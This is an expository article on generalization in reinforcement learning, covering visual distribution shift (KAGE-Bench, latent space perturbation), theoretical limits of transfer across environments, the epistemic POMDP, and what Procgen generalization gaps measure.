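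In the third test, even a perfect decoder may not help. If the reward has moved from the hall's left door to its right door, a robot that recognizes the hall will still go left.

Suppose an agent trains in N buildings with S rooms each, and each picture could come from only one room in one building. The buildings then form one Block MDP with NS latent states. The guarantee covers new pictures from all N buildings, with a number of samples polynomial in N, but it does not cover pictures from other buildings.

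### When only the appearance changes

Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, give an exact description of the second test. For a policy π that looks only at the current image o, they define the policy it induces on the latent states as

π_new(a | s) = average of π(a | o) over the images o that state s produces in the new scene.

They prove that π earns exactly as much in the new scene as π_new would earn if the agent could see the latent states. Any loss therefore comes from the agent taking different actions in the same states. If the robot's decoder misreads 30% of the pictures of the repainted hall, the induced policy goes left in the hall with probability 0.7, and the robot earns 0.85 on average. Rare mistakes compound over many steps. In the combination lock with east and west rooms, a robot that confuses the two rooms in one picture out of twenty opens a 20-step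 lock only 0.95^20 ≈ 36% of the time.

Cherepanov and colleagues measured such losses in a simple platform game where the agent runs right and jumps over obstacles. They built 34 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in each pair have identical dynamics and rewards but differ in one visual setting. For each pair, they trained PPO with a convolutional network on the first scene, using ten seeds of 25 million steps each, and tested it on both.

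| What changed | Success in training scenes | Success in changed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Look of the agent | 76% | 60% |
| Added distractors | 81% | 56% |
| Background | 90% | 42% |
| Colour of the level layout | 86% | 32% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% |
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 83% | 11% |

Only the images changed, so these are failures of perception. A policy that ignores the image and always runs right and jumps succeeds in 59% of episodes, although its return is far lower. In five of the six groups, the trained agents succeeded less often than that on average in the changed scenes. Under the filters they still covered about 88% of their usual distance, so they seem to have made a few decisive mistakes rather than lost all control.

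The researchers chose the pairs after a pilot study to include both mild and severe cases, so the averages do not show how often a visual change causes trouble in general. They also recorded the best success rate each run reached at any point in training, separately for each scene. This probably makes the losses look smaller than they would be if the designer could not test the agent on the new scene.

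More variety in the training images helped a great deal. On purple, lime and indigo backgrounds, agents trained only on black lost 98.9% of their success rate, compared with 18.8% for agents trained on red, green and blue. With several colours in training, a decoder that depends on one colour no longer fits the data. Altering the training images also helped, but less reliably. Covering random patches with solid colours improved results on seven of the eight hardest pairs but still left large gaps. Random cropping and resizing stopped PPO from learning the game at all, probably because the agent needs exact positions to time its jumps.

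### Where the features go

In *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues examined how such changes affect an encoder's output. They trained an encoder in a similar platform game with a fixed appearance, then froze the encoder. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which its output varied most over the training images. They then held the game state fixed and changed only the background, the distractors or the look of the agent.

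The output mostly moved along directions that were already important in training. The ten main ones accounted for 87.5% of the squared shift in the average output with a new background, 96.1% with new distractors and 85.2% with a new appearance for the agent. The new images therefore moved familiar features to values that were rare or absent in training, rather than producing a new kind of feature vector.

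This suggests giving the policy practice there. The method, Latent Space Perturbation (LSP), adds noise to the encoder's output z during training:

z + sum over i of p_i · σ_i · ε_i · v_i,

where v_i is the i-th main direction, σ_i is the standard deviation of the training outputs along it, ε_i is a random draw from a standard normal distribution and p_i sets the strength. In the platform game, a strength of about 0.9 worked best and raised the average return by up to 20% compared with plain PPO. Equal noise in every direction made PPO worse, so the choice of directions matters.

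The researchers also tested LSP on a simulated robot arm that has to open a door. After about 520,000 steps, the average reward in changed scenes was near 20 with LSP and about 13 without it. LSP also beat plain PPO on all five games tested from Procgen, a benchmark with randomly generated levels, although a method called CTRL was clearly better than LSP on one. The Procgen results use the best strength and noise schedule for each game, which favours LSP.

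LSP helps less when the new images shift the features in directions that were unimportant in training. Inverting all colours had this effect, as did changing the background, distractors and agent together. LSP also cannot restore information that the encoder discarded. If the encoder in the hall-and-yard example keeps only the wall colour, training with noisy features will not help the robot detect the lamp.

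An encoder trained on millions of photographs is more likely to have kept that information. Jones and colleagues, who found that pretraining did not speed up learning, also tested their agents in changed scenes. With a new table texture, agents whose encoder was trained from scratch did worse than random behaviour, while agents with a partly fine-tuned DINOv2 lost 28% of their return. In the driving task, agents trained from scratch lost 87% of their return in fog, rain and darkness, compared with 33% for agents with a frozen DINOv2.

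Fine-tuning the whole encoder removed most of this advantage under the strongest changes. The fully fine-tuned encoders also became much worse at classifying ordinary photographs, which suggests that training on the task had overwritten what they had learned in pretraining. Changing the objects and their positions without a new texture lowered performance by an average of only 4.7% across all agents.

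### Similar environments that share an optimal policy

The third test changes the task itself, so the agent needs training environments that have something in common with the new environment. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) ask how similar the environments have to be. They let the agent see the state, which leaves out perception.

If the environments are extremely similar, a policy learned in one of them works in all. Suppose that for every state and action, the rewards in two environments differ by at most ξ_r and the transition probabilities by at most ξ_tr in total variation distance. The Simulation Lemma, a classical result, then bounds the difference in any policy's value by H·(ξ_r + ξ_tr). With H = 100 steps and differences of 0.0001, the values differ by at most 0.02. With differences of 0.01 or more, the bound is at least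 1, which is uninformative when total rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Malik and colleagues therefore add a second requirement. A family of environments satisfies Weak Proximity if

- the environments have the same states and actions, and their rewards and transitions differ by at most ξ_r and ξ_tr
- one deterministic policy is within α of optimal in all of them, from the starting state.

Strong Proximity has the same first condition but requires the shared policy to be within α of optimal from every state, including states the policy never visits.

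The difference is visible in two buildings with two wings each. The robot first chooses a wing and then turns left or right.

| Wing and turn | Reward in building 1 | Reward in building 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| East wing, left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| East wing, right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| West wing, left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| West wing, right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"West wing, then left" is optimal from the start in both buildings, so Weak Proximity holds with α = 0. Strong Proximity fails because no single policy is optimal in the east wing of both buildings. A robot that trains in one building has no reason to prefer the west wing, because it can earn a reward of 1 in either wing.

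### Finding the one wing that works everywhere

For their lower bound, Malik and colleagues use a binary tree with H levels, which splits halfway down into 2^(H/2−1) wings. The family contains the same number of buildings, all with this floor plan. In building i, the route to the i-th end room of each ordinary wing gives a total reward of 1. In one secret wing, the only rewarded route leads to the same end room in every building. The reward comes in small amounts of order 1/H along the last part of a route, so any two buildings have nearly identical rewards at each step.

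Each building is easy to solve by itself. In one version of the construction with H = 100, rewards of about 0.034 begin 21 levels into a wing. A robot with a simulator can pick any wing, check the roughly two million rooms on that level until it finds a reward, and then follow the rewards to the end. The construction also includes features, based on almost perpendicular vectors, that make an optimal policy linear in each building but contain no information about the secret wing.

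A route that is optimal in one building earns almost no reward in most others. Any route that does not end in the secret room earns at most 2/H on average over the buildings, or 0.02 for H = 100. To do better, the robot has to find the secret wing among 2^49 (about 560 trillion) wings.

By the theorem, any algorithm needs on the order of min{A^H, 2^d} queries to find, with probability at least 1/2, a policy whose average value is within 1/4 of the best linear policy's. The wings in the construction account for only about 2^(H/2) queries, which is still exponential. The result holds even with deterministic transitions and a full simulator. The robot also sees its state perfectly and can visit as many different buildings as it likes, so the failure comes from exploration.

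If the robot can practise in the test building, it can always learn that building from scratch, but learning it substantially faster still requires exponentially many queries during training. Matching results hold for families in which the rewards are identical and the transitions differ by order 1/H.

Strong Proximity removes the difficulty if all environments share the same deterministic transitions. Malik and colleagues' method builds one sequence of actions. At each step, it samples n environments and tries every action in each. For each action, it adds the immediate reward to an estimate of the best value obtainable from the next state in that environment, then averages these sums over the environments. It keeps the action with the highest average.

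Under Weak Proximity, this average can be misleading. In the small example, the best obtainable value is 1 in either wing of either building, so the two wings have equal averages. But the robot can obtain 1 in both east wings only by acting differently in each. Under Strong Proximity with α = 0, one policy achieves the best value from the next state in every environment. That policy therefore achieves the average of the best values, so the method can safely use it.

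The method uses n = (H²/ε²)·log(2HA/δ) environments per step. With probability at least 1 − δ, it gets within ε + 3H(α + β) of the best average value, where β is the error of the value estimates. For 20 steps, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, n is about 300,000. The rewards may differ between environments by any amount, as long as the shared policy remains near-optimal in all of them. Malik and colleagues call the guarantee preliminary because its assumptions of deterministic transitions and a common set of states are unrealistic. If the images came from different buildings, the robot would already need a decoder that works in all of them.

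### Not knowing which environment this is

An agent in a new environment may also have too little information to know what the right action is. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) shows that this changes the kind of problem the agent faces. After training in a limited number of environments, several possibilities M remain for the new one. The agent should therefore maximize

average of V^π_M over M drawn from P(M | training data).

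The true M stays the same throughout the episode, but the agent cannot observe it directly. Even if each possible environment is an ordinary MDP with visible states, the whole problem is partially observable (a POMDP), meaning that the current observation does not contain everything relevant. The paper calls it the epistemic POMDP because the partial observability comes only from the agent's limited knowledge.

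Its main example is a guessing game. The agent sees a picture and guesses what it shows. Each wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the same picture stays until the agent is right. For training pictures, the best policy is to name the correct label at once. Suppose the agent sees a new picture of a piece of clothing and, based on its training data, the label is "shirt" with probability 0.6, "coat" with probability 0.3 and "pullover" with probability 0.1. If the game ends after 20 guesses, the average number of wrong guesses is as follows.

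| Strategy | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 8.0 |
| Guess one of the three labels uniformly at random | 2.0 |
| Guess each label with its own probability | 1.9 |
| Guess each label with probability proportional to the square root of its own | 1.7 |
| Try "shirt", then "coat", then "pullover" | 0.5 |

A supervised learner gets one guess, so its best answer is "shirt" regardless of how confident it is. In the game, repeating "shirt" 20 times does worse than guessing at random among the three labels, because the agent makes 20 mistakes whenever the picture shows something else.

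The best strategy needs memory to rule out labels that have already failed. Without memory, the agent has to randomize. If it guesses label i with probability π_i, it needs 1/π_i guesses on average when i is correct (ignoring the limit of 20). Averaged over the possible labels, this is Σ p_i/π_i, which is smallest when π_i is proportional to √p_i. An agent that knew the label would need neither memory nor randomness, so training it to act optimally on every training picture does not teach it how to behave when it is unsure.

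This failure comes from having too few environments. More training pictures would bring the probabilities closer to 0 and 1, and every strategy except uniform guessing would then perform about equally well. With a fixed number of environments, the agent can still do better by taking its uncertainty into account. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* approximates this with an ensemble of policies and reports significant gains over earlier methods on Procgen.

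### What the Procgen gap measures

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, which has since been the standard test of generalization. It has 16 games, and a random generator chooses each level's layout, object placement and graphics. The generalization gap is the average score on the training levels minus the average score on other levels from the same generator.

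Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents strongly overfitted small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between scores on training levels and new levels took up to 10,000 training levels. The algorithm and the network stayed the same, so much of the gap on small sets came from training on too few levels. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain number also raised scores on the training levels, because what the agent learned on some levels helped it with others.

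An agent that fails to explore can appear to generalize perfectly. In eight of the games, PPO trained on a single level where random play almost never finds a reward, and it scored 0 on all eight after 200 million steps. Such an agent would probably also score 0 on new levels that are equally hard, leaving no gap between its training and test scores.

A gap therefore means little without a reference score. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, proposed using the score of random play on the same levels. Keshari trained PPO on 200 levels of eight games for 8 million steps, with six runs per game, and tested it on 100 new levels. The table shows average scores on the new levels for five of the games. "Sampled" means the agent draws each action from its policy's probabilities, and "greedy" means it always takes the most probable one.

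| Game | Random play | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | −2.7 | 22.9 | 25.8 |
| Starpilot | 1.7 | 18.4 | 17.9 |
| Coinrun | 3.3 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Miner | 1.2 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| Heist | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

In Miner, the same network scores five times as much as random play when it samples its actions, but only half as much as random play when it is greedy, always taking the most probable action. The guessing game suggests that this happens because a greedy agent can repeat the same mistake until the episode ends. Keshari considers this plausible but did not isolate the cause. Another possible explanation is that several Procgen actions have the same effect, so the probability of the best choice is split between them. Merging these actions did not raise the greedy scores, which is evidence against this explanation.

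Most published generalization gaps were measured with policies that sample their actions. Keshari checked the code of twelve earlier projects and found that eleven test on new levels. All eleven sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents during testing, and nine of them have no explicit setting for this in the test code.

The gap between scores on training levels and new levels can be a misleading measure of generalization, as results on Heist show. In this game, the agent has to find keys in a maze and steal a gem, and it scores 10 on a level if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. The gap for the sampled policy was 1.5 after 8 million steps and 3.9 in longer runs of 25 million steps. The larger gap came almost entirely from the training levels, where the score was 6.9 instead of 4.4, well above the 3.5 for random play. The score on new levels hardly differed (2.9 and 3.0) and was indistinguishable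 from random play in both cases.

The longer runs also used more parallel environments, so the extra steps may not be the only reason for the rise. The agents were also weak by the benchmark's standards, averaging 0.19 on new levels after 8 million steps, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best possible score. The finding about Heist probably does not depend on their weakness, because Cobbe and colleagues' Heist agents also ended up scoring close to random play on new levels in the easy version of the game.

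Exploration cannot explain the Heist result, because the agents in the longer runs solved about 69% of the training levels. They learned something about those 200 levels that did not carry over to new ones. Zelezetsky and colleagues' agents scored higher on Heist with LSP than with plain PPO, so perception may be part of the problem. But Procgen changes the maze and the graphics together. Separating the two causes would require testing agents on new mazes with familiar graphics and on familiar mazes with new graphics.
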